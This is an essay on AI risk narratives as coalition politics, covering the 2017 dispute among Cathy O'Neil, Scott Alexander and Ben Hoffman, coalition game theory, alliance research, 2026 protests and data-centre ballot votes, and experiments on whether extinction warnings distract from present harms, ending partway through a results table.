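# AI risk narratives as coalition politics, and the "superweapon" argument

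## The 2017 argument over AI's future and the people who describe it

An AI risk narrative is a public account of how artificial intelligence is causing harm or will cause it. Some concern the harm AI does now through biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Others concern existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Two research and advocacy communities have grown up around these worries, AI safety, which works on catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which works on present harms. They overlap in places and have quarrelled for years.

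Part of the argument is about what AI systems can do, whom they have hurt, and whether people could lose control of them. Evidence on these points is object-level. The rest of the argument is about the people making the claims. For example, a critic may say that rich men warn of extinction because the warning makes their own work look important. That accusation is meta-level, because it concerns why people say something rather than whether it is true. People easily slide from one level to the other, since a suspicious motive makes a claim feel false. But a speaker's sincerity doesn't determine whether a warning is correct.

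Critics often add to such accusations the claim that a story about AI's dangers serves mainly to hold together a coalition, a set of people or groups who act together for some purpose but have different reasons. Some defenders of AI safety answer that these critics are discrediting a whole kind of person. The critics' allies reply that the people with the rockets and the research labs are hardly the ones in danger. These arguments all appeared within a few weeks in October 2017, in an essay, an angry reply, a defence of the essay and two comment threads.

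### Four kinds of futurist

"Know Thy Futurist", an essay by Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, came out in Boston Review on 4 October 2017. O'Neil announced it on her blog that morning, in mathbabe's *Essays* (2017). She defined a futurist as anyone who spends serious time, paid or not, forming theories about society's future, and she counted herself as one. She thought many futurists' predictions were silly and rather religious, but she took futurists seriously because they had money, political influence and access to the algorithms that increasingly govern ordinary lives. Google, IBM, Ford and the US Department of Defense all employed futurists.

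O'Neil rated futurists on two scales, how much they believed in a singularity and how worried they were. She described the singularity as a moment when technology improves so fast, and at such an increasing rate, that it changes the terms of existence. In some versions a computer becomes self-aware, and in others people merge with machines. The two scales gave her four groups, and she described the people in each as well as their beliefs. Of the names below, only "technoutopianists" is hers; she otherwise used numbers.

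| Group | Expects a singularity | Worried | Wealth, as O'Neil described it | Sex and race, as O'Neil described them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity enthusiasts | Yes | No | In the top 0.1 percent | Mostly young or middle-aged white men |
| Singularity worriers | Yes | Yes | No general statement | Majority men, with more women than among the enthusiasts; race not mentioned |
| Technoutopianists | No | No | Not super-wealthy, but hoping to be richer | More women still; race not mentioned |
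| Worried sceptics | No | Yes | No money and little influence | Majority women, gay men and people of colour |

O'Neil was harshest on the enthusiasts, among whom she placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Seasteaders (libertarians who want to build floating cities outside any government's jurisdiction) and investors in schemes for living forever. She traced their ideas to novels they had read as "sex-starved teenagers". More seriously, she accused them of what she called the "I win" blind spot, the belief that a system must be good if it works for me. She wrote that these men were ready to install hardware in their brains because they had never been oppressed, presumably meaning that they had not thought to ask who else might control it.

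She was gentler with the singularity worriers, whom she called "fundamentally sympathetic figures but woefully simplistic" about current human problems. She included the readers of LessWrong, a website the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky created for people who want to reason with fewer biases. She also included part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. That part had turned from current suffering to existential risk. She said the technoutopianists sell optimism to people who want to buy it. One of her examples was a futurist at the credit card company Capital One whose job was to focus on "positive futures".

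She openly counted herself among the worried sceptics, who were concerned about software already in use, such as personality tests that screen out qualified job applicants, crime-risk scores that lead judges to pass longer sentences, and a Facebook algorithm she thought powerful enough to manipulate democracy. She wrote that the new data science institutes had few such people because their complaints conflicted with the institutes' commercial goals.

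O'Neil classified futurists to help readers understand their motives and backgrounds, "however unscientifically", and so prepare for a political struggle over "whose narrative of the future" to fight for. She named as contenders tech oligarchs who want flying cars and eternal life, and gig workers who want affordable health care. In her last paragraph, she wrote that it was all "about power and influence".

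O'Neil never argued about whether a singularity will come. She called existential risks unlikely but gave no reason. The closest she came to an argument was her remark that technologists like to talk about chess and Go because those games have a clear winner, whereas a planet short of clean water has no such clear measure of success. That is a fair point against easy optimism, but it has little bearing on the people in her scheme who expect and dread a singularity. Even a friendly summary could overlook them. On the site e-flux conversations, *Know Thy Futurist* said that the optimists in O'Neil's essay tend to be rich, white and male and the pessimists tend to come from marginalised populations, but by O'Neil's own account one of the two pessimistic groups is mostly men.

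### Alexander's five objections

Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the people O'Neil had described as worriers, replied on 9 October in the Slate Star Codex post *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He said he was furious and compared her account of futurism to the account of religion in a Jack Chick tract, a crude evangelical comic. He then limited himself to five objections.

Alexander's main objection was that O'Neil claimed to tell readers what to think about the future without ever making an argument about it. He reconstructed her reasoning as saying that three of the groups contain privileged white men and the remaining group contains women, gay men and people of colour, so the remaining group is right and no singularity will come. O'Neil never explicitly drew that inference. Alexander also stretched her text, since she described only the enthusiasts as white men who had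 never been oppressed. But his objection had some basis. While describing her own group, O'Neil dismissed what most futurists discuss as "sci-fi fantasies". That is a judgement about the future itself, yet almost everything before it in her Boston Review piece describes people.

Alexander also wrote that O'Neil did not know what a singularity was. He defined it as a point at which technological progress becomes nearly infinitely fast and nobody can predict what follows, and he complained that she had illustrated it with life extension, "cryogenics" and the blood of young people. This objection is weaker than he made it sound, because O'Neil had given a similar definition and he left out her remark that the worst future these enthusiasts can imagine for themselves is life as software in the cloud. His objection about Elon Musk was stronger. O'Neil put Musk among the worriers but thought that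 he "probably" belonged with the enthusiasts because he was so rich. Alexander quoted only the second part, but if the groups are defined by belief and worry, Musk's wealth should not affect which one he belongs to.

Alexander's third complaint was about which technologies O'Neil thought it respectable to care about. He counted five worries that she allowed to people who are not privileged white men, and said all five were forms of algorithmic bias, though the Facebook algorithm and the Starbucks scheduling software in her essay do not really fit that description. He also accused her of treating "better quality of life through medical breakthroughs" as something only white men could want. In context, she was accusing the enthusiasts of insincerity, not objecting to medicine. She said, without support, that they talk about such breakthroughs in public while privately caring about technical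 fixes and resenting cautious doctors.

Alexander's fourth objection has held up best, because it is partly a matter of record. O'Neil had set the groups against one another, and Alexander replied that they were allies or even the same people. He asked readers to imagine an article that split climate scientists into those who indulge in science fiction about drowned cities and those who study real problems such as hurricanes and spreading deserts. Most people who worry about the climate worry about both. They may disagree over how much to spend on seawalls today and how much on power plants that pay off in twenty years, but Alexander thought it would be ridiculous to treat them as enemies over this.

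Alexander's chief example was the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI of January 2017, which he had attended and written up in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He wrote that people who cared mostly about far-future scenarios organised it, yet leading specialists in algorithmic bias attended and their topic got plenty of airtime. By the end, in his account, every participant had signed principles that urged work on both near-term and long-term problems.

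The other records partly support Alexander's account. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, says the five-day event brought together AI researchers from universities and companies and prominent people from economics, law, ethics and philosophy. It also says it surveyed the attendees and kept 23 principles that each had the support of at least 90% of them, so agreement was wide but not quite unanimous. The principles did cover more than superintelligence. In its summary, the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab highlights compliance with existing laws and human rights, as well as global standards to prevent an AI arms race. The claim about airtime rests on Alexander's word, because the conference discouraged attendees from reporting who said what and the organisers put only approved talks online.

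The two camps did meet, but at an event that belonged to one of them. The existential-risk institutes were well represented. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2017) reported that all three of its co-founders gave talks or sat on panels. Alexander recalled in Slate Star Codex that he spent the first night star-struck among people such as the founder of Skype and the makers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Such a guest list is compatible with O'Neil's complaint that people like her had no money and little influence.

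Alexander also cited a $500,000 gift from Jed McCaleb, founder of the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the long-term dangers of AI. The gift connects a cryptocurrency entrepreneur to the singularity worriers but not to the worried sceptics. To the sceptics, Alexander offered the possibility that cryptocurrency might one day let poor people borrow from one another without going through a biased bank, which was a hope rather than an existing case of cooperation. Asilomar is really the only evidence he gave that O'Neil's group had allies in the others.

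Alexander's last objection was to O'Neil's claim that, for the average person, there is no difference between the singularity that futurists imagine and a world where automated decisions already put them on the losing side. He was aghast, and replied that if the bad kind of singularity happens, the average person will notice, "Because you will be very, very dead". He added that nobody had to believe in a singularity to see the point, since the question was whether it would matter if it came. He was right. O'Neil went on to say that a person stuck in a miserable job does not care whether a superintelligence or the Starbucks scheduling system is responsible. That is plausible if the person is alive in both cases, but the worriers fear a future in which that person is dead.

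Alexander ended his reply in Slate Star Codex with Samuel Madden, an Anglican clergyman in Ireland who published a novel in 1733 made up of letters from 1999. Nothing in Madden's 1999 had advanced beyond 1733, and the letter-writers mainly reported that Catholics were still very bad. Alexander thought O'Neil had made the same petty use of the future. But he did the same when he suggested that she judged technologies by whether "gross male nerds" supported them, and that she was interested in futurism only as a way to send the right class signals. Those are also meta-level accusations, and he offered no more evidence for them than she had for her guesses about anybody's adolescence. Three readers mentioned his reply in the comments on mathbabe, and one of them pleaded at length for her to engage with her opponents as intelligent people. No answer from her appears there.

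### Hoffman's defence of O'Neil

Ben Hoffman took up the dispute in *Defense against discourse* by the middle of the month. He belonged to Alexander's circle and conceded Alexander's main point, that O'Neil does not engage with the content of futurists' arguments and that this is a problem. But he disputed that she had made a mistake. Making an argument can have effects beyond stating a claim, such as recruiting allies or raising money. Hoffman read O'Neil as caring about the content of the arguments only so far as it influences those effects. On this reading, she sees the futurists' ideology as part of how a coalition forms, and thinks only a sucker would debate it on its merits.

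Hoffman explained the clash by supposing that Alexander lived among "scribes", who use words to describe things and will change their lives because of an argument, while O'Neil lived among "actors", who use words mainly as commands or to build coalitions. Among actors, it can be sensible to ask who is speaking before asking whether what they say is true, which Hoffman found both reasonable and sad. He then retranslated the syllogism that Alexander had mocked: people we have reason to distrust hold three of the four possible beliefs, and members of our coalition hold the fourth, so we should build the fourth into our narrative. This reasoning is worthless for predicting what will happen, but it is at least coherent as a way to decide whom to side with.

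Hoffman concluded that it must be acceptable somewhere to engage with the content of futurists' arguments, and also with their social role. He considered it honest for an essay to announce that it will do the second. Taking offense at such an essay, he wrote, amounts to asking people to keep quiet and pretend that nobody uses stories about the future to mark who belongs to which side. He thought that if the scribes really are more trustworthy than other people, they should find ways to show it.

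The rule is a good one, but it is less clear that it applies to O'Neil's essay. She said near the top that she would study motives. One commenter on Hoffman's blog thought this settled the matter, because the essay was about what to think of futurists and Alexander had misread it as being about what to think of the future. But O'Neil also called the futurists' subject fantasy, and a study of motives cannot establish that.

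Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer from the same circle, objected on different grounds. He granted, for the sake of argument, that people may look at speakers instead of arguments, but he called the essay a hit piece because it was unfair about the speakers. He estimated that 60% of what O'Neil wrote about LessWrong concerned Roko's basilisk, a notorious thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who imagined it and did not help to create it. A count of the two paragraphs gives about the same share. O'Neil did credit effective altruists with "enormous international charitable contributions", but Mowshowitz considered this kind of concession a trick to seem fair before the mockery starts. Michael Vassar, also in the thread, said that O'Neil had made up the demographics, and pointed to the immigrants, Jews and gay and genderqueer people among those she was describing. Neither he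 nor O'Neil gave any figures.

Hoffman qualified his earlier remark that he was shocked at how good the essay was, explaining that he meant good compared with Alexander's description of it. A commenter he addressed as Shauna had followed O'Neil's blog for some time and found her as reflective and as interested in the truth as Alexander. Shauna thought everyone was both scribe and actor, in proportions that vary with the occasion. Hoffman mostly agreed, but he insisted that a factual disagreement remained about how many of the people who hold a scribe's job are honestly doing it.

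### Superweapons and coalitions

Hoffman's post also appeared on a second site, where readers argued less about O'Neil's manners and more about power. One commenter agreed that it is reasonable to look into a movement's motives when asking what the world would be like if that movement had more influence, but objected that O'Neil had treated groups as having fixed natures instead of discussing their biases and incentives. The commenter said this "furthers a certain superweapon" that people were then building against groups considered privileged. "Superweapon" is Alexander's 2014 term for a set of statements that are harmless individually but together discredit every member of a group.

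The commenter also sketched an essay that O'Neil might have written, arguing that optimists are more likely than other people to become entrepreneurs, so entrepreneurs will tend to overestimate the good that technology does. This is still a meta-level claim, but its mechanism is checkable and would apply to optimistic entrepreneurs of any race or sex. Much of what O'Neil wrote about the enthusiasts was instead identity-based critique, meaning criticism of a view on the basis of its holders' race, sex, class or social position.

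The retort that followed was "Which side is building the superweapons again?" According to this retort, one side included a man who was building rockets and planning a base on Mars (evidently Musk), somebody who had frightened him by saying that a hostile AI would follow him there, and several parties who openly planned to build a superintelligence that would overthrow every government on Earth. The other side had written some magazine articles making fun of them.

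The retort is a good line, but it is about a weapon made of machines, and the first commenter meant one made of words, so both could be right. It also treats the people who want to build a superintelligence and the people who fear one as a single side, though O'Neil had at least separated them. It does show how lopsided the contest looked to O'Neil. Another commenter said the two sides were hardly having the same argument. One had stopped contesting the social questions and the other the intellectual ones, so neither got a proper critique from the other.

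Hoffman later said that he had been unclear, and that distrust of clever arguments was only part of his point. Another important part was to see the narratives as "coordination mechanisms for coalitions with various short-term goals and methods". A coordination mechanism is anything that lets people expect the same action from one another and so act together. On this view, a story about AI's dangers might help a coalition act together even if most of the people telling it had not examined it, as long as each could count on the others to rally to it.

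He was talking about futurists, but the idea isn't limited to them. O'Neil said in Boston Review that her purpose was to prepare for a political struggle. She named the two sides, said which was hers, and told a story about harmful algorithms in which gig workers, job applicants, prisoners and residents of over-policed neighbourhoods all have the same opponent. Of the texts in the exchange, hers looks most like an attempt to build a coalition. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post does a little of this too. Toward the end he begins to write "we", and promises that we will fight to end poverty, disease and death in spite of articles like hers. These appeals don't show that O'Neil is wrong about crime-risk scores or that Alexander is wrong about extinction.

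The exchange ended with little settled about what AI risk narratives do for the people who tell and hear them, who holds or seeks power over AI, or what the answers to those questions would show about AI itself. Hoffman, who had gone further than anyone in defending O'Neil's suspicion, told a commenter on his blog that the core arguments for worrying about AI safety were correct, but he thought much of their effect had little to do with their content.

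## How a story about danger can hold a coalition together

Suppose a hundred people in a town dislike something an AI company is doing, and a campaign against it will succeed if at least 40 of them join. Each person who joins loses an evening and has some trouble with their boss, which we can count as a loss of 1 unit. If the campaign succeeds, each person who joined gains 3 units. If p is the chance of success, the expected gain is 3p, so joining makes sense when 3p is greater than 1, or when p is greater than 1/3.

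But p depends on everybody else. If all hundred expect the others to stay at home, they all stay at home, and if they all expect a crowd, they all come. Either expectation proves right, even though the company has done the same thing in both cases. The switch from one outcome to the other can be sudden. Suppose each person thinks every other person has a 30% chance of turning up, independently of the rest. The chance that at least 39 of the other 99 will come is then about 3%, and joining is a waste of time. If the 30% rises to 50%, the chance becomes about 99%.

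A public story can produce that jump. If each of the hundred gets a private letter about the company, they all know about the danger, but none knows whether the neighbours care. If they hear the same news together at a public meeting, each person knows that the others heard it, and that the others know this too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Common knowledge raises p whether the story is true, exaggerated or invented, as long as people expect one another to respond to the story.

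The psychologists DeScioli and Kurzban (2012) applied similar reasoning to quarrels. Bystanders who have to take sides can limit the harm from fighting by all choosing the same side, which they can do by following a public signal, such as what each party to the quarrel has done. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by ignoring the signal while everyone else follows it. Traffic lights work this way, and drivers don't have to believe that those with the green light deserve to go first.

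The example assumed that only those who join benefit. Often everybody benefits, as when a campaign stops a polluting project, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Signals of loyalty help counter this. Someone who repeats the story in public, especially at the risk of upsetting friends or an employer, gives others a reason to expect them to show up and will be embarrassed if they don't. A common opponent also helps, because people who disagree about what is wrong can still agree on whom to protest against.

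So far, whether the story is true has not affected the decision to join. Now suppose success is worth 3 if the danger is real and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability that it is real, and assume the campaign is equally likely to succeed either way. The condition for joining becomes pq > 1/3. With p at 0.9, a person should join only if q is above about 0.37. If new evidence lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3, that person should not join, however many others do.

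Many people will be somewhere in between. Suppose success is worth 2 for some other reason, such as a lower electricity bill, and a further 1 if the danger is real. The condition is then p(2 + q) > 1, and at p = 0.9 it holds even when q is zero. Such a person may sincerely believe in the danger, but no evidence about it will change what they do. A coalition with other goals should therefore be less sensitive to evidence about the danger than one without them. An observer can look for this difference, but small changes in the evidence won't reveal much, because someone who cares only about the danger can reasonably carry on when their q drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

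A mixed coalition can also tempt the members who care least about the danger to be dishonest about it. Suppose 70 of the hundred care only about the danger and 30 care only about their bills. If the 70 stop believing in the danger, the campaign collapses because the 30 cannot reach 40 by themselves, though their bills are as high as ever. The 30 therefore have a reason to keep the others frightened, whatever they privately think. If there were 45 of them, they would not need the others to believe in the danger.

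### Warnings, competence and allies

Rumours, taboos and witch scares may so often concern danger partly because people who give warnings seem to know more. Boyer and Parren (2015) tested this explanation in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*. They showed Americans recruited online pairs of product descriptions that differed mainly in one sentence. For example, one description of a trek through the Amazon mentioned leeches that cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Of the 111 participants who had taken long enough to read everything, 73% thought the author who mentioned the leeches was more competent, and 22% chose the other author. Most also chose the author who included a warning when the descriptions were of a computer program (69%) or a stew recipe (56%). Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one third, because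 participants could also answer "don't know". Hardly anybody did, so one half is a fairer comparison, which makes the recipe result weak.

Four more studies narrowed the explanation. When Boyer and Parren replaced the neutral sentence with one that was negative but not threatening, such as a remark about the region's poverty, the warning still had a similar advantage. The warning lost its advantage for a seaside resort and a brand of nappies, whose two descriptions had seemed about equally dangerous in a preliminary test. In another study, participants read the descriptions one after the other and rated how useful each was. The first description got about the same rating with a warning (5.4 out of 7) as without one (5.5). The warning helped only when readers had already seen a description that lacked it. In the last study, authors who gave warnings seemed more competent but less pleasant.

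So the person who warns gains by comparison with someone who describes the same thing without a warning, which is roughly what happens when a worrier and an optimist share a stage. But the threats in the study were trivial, and Boyer and Parren could only conjecture that the effect would be as strong for serious ones. Participants were also judging authors, not deciding whether to join anything. Their judgement may have been sensible, since a guide who knows about the leeches probably does know more about the trek. More troublingly, Boyer and Parren suggested, in what they called speculation, that people seldom test warnings, so someone who spreads false ones may keep the reputation they bring.

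Research on political alliances comes closer to Hoffman's claim. Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) argue in *Strange Bedfellows* that political belief systems come from alliances, not from abstract values such as equality. People choose their allies, then defend them with whatever moral principles are convenient, which produces a patchwork of beliefs. This fits survey figures in one of the paper's notes, where 34% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans said that atheists face a lot of discrimination. For evangelical Christians, the figures were 23% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans. Each party sees more discrimination against its own allies, and neither seems more sensitive to discrimination in general. The blog Exploring the Problem Space quotes the paper on another study, in which participants' opposition to higher insurance premiums in a risky neighbourhood depended strongly on who lived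 there. In an earlier dissertation, Pinsof used US election survey data to test the theory against explanations based on how egalitarian people are, and reported support for the alliance theory on every policy he examined.

In one of a dozen commentaries the journal published on the paper, *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, Brandt and Cassario compared the theory with a rival, that people dislike groups whose values seem to conflict with their own. Using a national survey from the 2016 election, they measured how far Republicans and Democrats differed in their coldness towards 16 groups, including feminists, the police and rich people. A group's perceived conservatism and the share of its members who voted for Donald Trump predicted this difference almost equally well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81, and each added something to the other. Muslims fitted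 the alliance theory best. Americans think of them as fairly conservative, but they mostly vote for Democrats, and Republicans are colder towards them than Democrats are. Votes were a poor predictor for feminists and union members, however. Brandt and Cassario said that their data could not show what causes what.

Pliskin (2023), in *The Full Equation*, objected that inconsistent principles are still principles. Only 32% of Republicans say that women should generally be able to have an abortion in the first three months, but 76% would allow it after a rape. Few people would conclude that Republicans have no moral views about abortion. Pliskin also pointed out that all the evidence for alliance theory comes from the United States, where a two-party system forces unlikely groups together. Given the commentaries, there is a good case that alliances shape what people believe, but a poor one that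 values have no influence. None of this research was about AI, but if the theory carries over, it should apply as much to people who worry about biased algorithms as to people who worry about extinction.

### Three versions of the coalition claim

Critics who say that AI risk narratives are really coalition politics may mean only that the narratives help some people act together. Or they may mean that the narratives spread because they do this, that the people telling them are insincere, or that the narratives are false. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

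To test whether a narrative has coalition effects, researchers would check whether people act together more readily after hearing it. The best test would compare people who hear it privately with people who hear it in public, since only the public telling should change what they expect of one another. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms. Each text gives its readers somebody to oppose: respectively, AI labs that don't take the danger seriously, regulators and pessimists who hold back progress, and those who profit from an unjust order. Each could help a coalition form, but the texts alone cannot show that anybody joined one. Still, this version of the claim is easy to believe, and it does little to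 discredit a narrative, since the people who correctly warned about lead in petrol also needed allies.

The claim that narratives spread because of their effects on coalitions is much harder to establish. Researchers would have to compare stories with equally good evidence that differ in their usefulness to a coalition, or follow one story for years to see whether its popularity tracks the evidence or the alliances. With AI, the evidence and the alliances have been changing at the same time. Boyer and Parren's experiments also suggest a competing explanation, that a warning could spread because it makes the speaker look competent, without binding any group together.

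A charge of insincerity needs evidence about the particular people accused, such as private messages that contradict what they say in public, or conduct that would make no sense if they believed their own warnings. Whether a story is false, a charge Hoffman was not making, depends on evidence about AI, and no study of how the story spreads can replace that. *It happened to a friend of a friend*, a paper on how people report the sources of rumours, recounts that rumours following natural disasters are often wildly inaccurate, while those that soldiers and office workers pass around about their own jobs are nearly always true, even though both kinds spread by word of mouth. The accurate ones tend to come with a precise source, a named person whose knowledge the listeners can judge and whom they can blame if the rumour is wrong.

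### Allies who mean different things

A coalition may also hold together because its members haven't noticed that they disagree. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, called this a "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years he had asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". He recalled 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and sensing where one's limbs are. Nearly everyone valued what they had described, and more than 80% seemed surprised by what others had said. They could all agree that consciousness matters morally because each took the word to mean the thing they valued.

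Critch argued that such an alliance grows because of the confusion. If it lasts, its members must be resisting attempts to clear up the meaning, on purpose or out of habit. His interviews are weak evidence for this, because he relied on memory and steered people away from words like "awareness" and "experience", on which many of them might have agreed. One reader marked the post down for its method but still thought the concept valuable, which seems about right.

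He listed "safety" and "alignment" among other words that might work the same way, though he declined to argue the point. Suppose all of the hundred townspeople want "AI safety", but 35 mean preventing extinction, 35 mean protecting children from chatbots, and 30 mean stopping biased decisions. No group can reach 40 alone. If each believes that all hundred share its meaning, everybody turns up, and anyone who asks "safe from what?" may wreck the campaign. That risk depends on what the campaign demands. A ban on new AI products might suit all three groups, in which case they lose nothing by being clear about their reasons, but a rule about chatbots for children would suit only one.

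A March 2026 declaration contains both vague and specific language. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, its backers include the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union, church groups and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. One of its five themes is "protecting the human experience", which an actor and a pastor can easily read in different ways. But the declaration also calls for criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, which is specific enough for the signatories to find out whether they agree.

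### The dispute over big-tent protests

AI safety advocates have been arguing about how closely to work with such allies. In early 2026 PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms. Before the march, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote that most people in AI safety favoured big-tent protests in theory but had misgivings about actually working with groups that don't emphasise existential risk. He was excited, and had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere.

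The march drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. The partnership probably helped, though worry about AI was growing anyway. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd that their concerns differed but they had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down."

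The argument for a broad coalition is that the same few companies are responsible for most of the harms, so people can oppose them together without agreeing on which harm is worst. Some safety advocates reply that the measures they want, such as an international pause negotiated with China, are so drastic that only politicians who understand the danger will adopt them. They see talk of present harms as mostly a distraction. In terms of the model, they doubt that the crowd's success would achieve their own goals. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, expected a mass movement to end up with crude messages and to "muddy the policy conversation" with misguided proposals. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view. Published after a violent attack that it traced to warnings of doom, it suggests that the mistake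 was to warn people before building a coalition that could turn their fear and anger into politics.

Miller had earlier responded to the worry about honesty by arguing that PauseAI's demand is hard to distort because it is in the group's name, and that its leaders can say openly that they care mostly about extinction and would like to join forces with artists who have lost work. Such a coalition isn't conflationary, because nobody is mistaken about anyone else's reasons. But this doesn't settle what happens after the march. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, and such an assembly might well vote against a pause.

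The reluctance is mutual. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that some opponents of AI dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype, while some safety advocates think, as the newsletter does, that campaigners against data centres greatly exaggerate their water use. The article discusses a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, which would ban data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. A person could support the bill because they fear human extinction or because they want to protect a local river.

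### Data centres on the ballot

Voters got a similar choice, on a smaller scale, on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says at least 33 of the votes went against data centres and at least six were outright bans. A consultancy quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The tallies differ, but in all of them the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

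Voters who rejected data centres had many reasons. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), which also ran in Mother Jones as *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), describes the vote as part of a long struggle over who has to live next to polluting industry. An organiser who had knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had fought pollution from warehouses and trucks for years, nearly 80% voted for restrictions. A professor in Ohio told FOX 2 Detroit that worries about electricity bills and the grid were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. One Kansas measure put a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable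 message* (Betz, 2026) also lists land use, local control and the economic effects of AI as reasons.

This looks very much like Hoffman's coalition with various short-term goals, and the goals are legitimate. Each has its own evidence, and a household can check its electricity bill without any view about superintelligence. The votes are weaker evidence for the power of a shared story. People can vote the same way without a common narrative, and voting in secret gives them no way to display loyalty. Extinction is not among the reasons given in these reports, and a safety advocate who counted these voters as allies might lose their support if their bills fell. Likewise, these campaigns could probably survive the discovery that the water claims are exaggerated, because so many of their supporters joined for other reasons.

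The other side has a mixed coalition too. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that AI companies and labour unions formed a group in September to fight for data centres. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides of the issue. It suggests that construction unions could use public hostility to data centres to demand safer work, job protection and a share of the profits from the companies they build for.

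## Whether warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms

Allies may still compete for the same journalists, donors and lawmakers. Many people who work on present harms believe they are losing this competition to people who warn of catastrophe. O'Neil's preference for focusing on harms that already exist partly reflected this complaint. It became much more common in 2023, after leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

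AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, published a careful version of the distraction argument in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to how longtermists rank problems. They define longtermism as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Suppose ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves ten million lives on average, which outranks any benefit from a rule against biased hiring software. Loi and colleagues concede that work on today's harms and research on long-term safety could, in theory, help each other. But they think this reasoning, backed by wealthy supporters, moves attention and resources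 to imagined catastrophes and leaves the systems already in use poorly governed.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who decides that way, but worrying about extinction does not depend on counting trillions of future people. If someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everybody now alive, the expected loss is about 400 million lives, which is enough to put extinction near the top of their priorities without any view about the far future. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion will not rank it that high unless they also count future generations. Much of the disagreement over priorities is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is.

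Whether the warnings distract from present harms is a separate factual question. They could make the public care less about those harms, divert money and researchers, or take up lawmakers' time. Experiments have tested only the effect on public concern. The evidence on money and research consists of comparisons over time, which provide little evidence about causes, and the evidence on lawmaking consists only of examples.

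### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the groups would see different content in the same tone.

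The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they said how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

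The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows whether they did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
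|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
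| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

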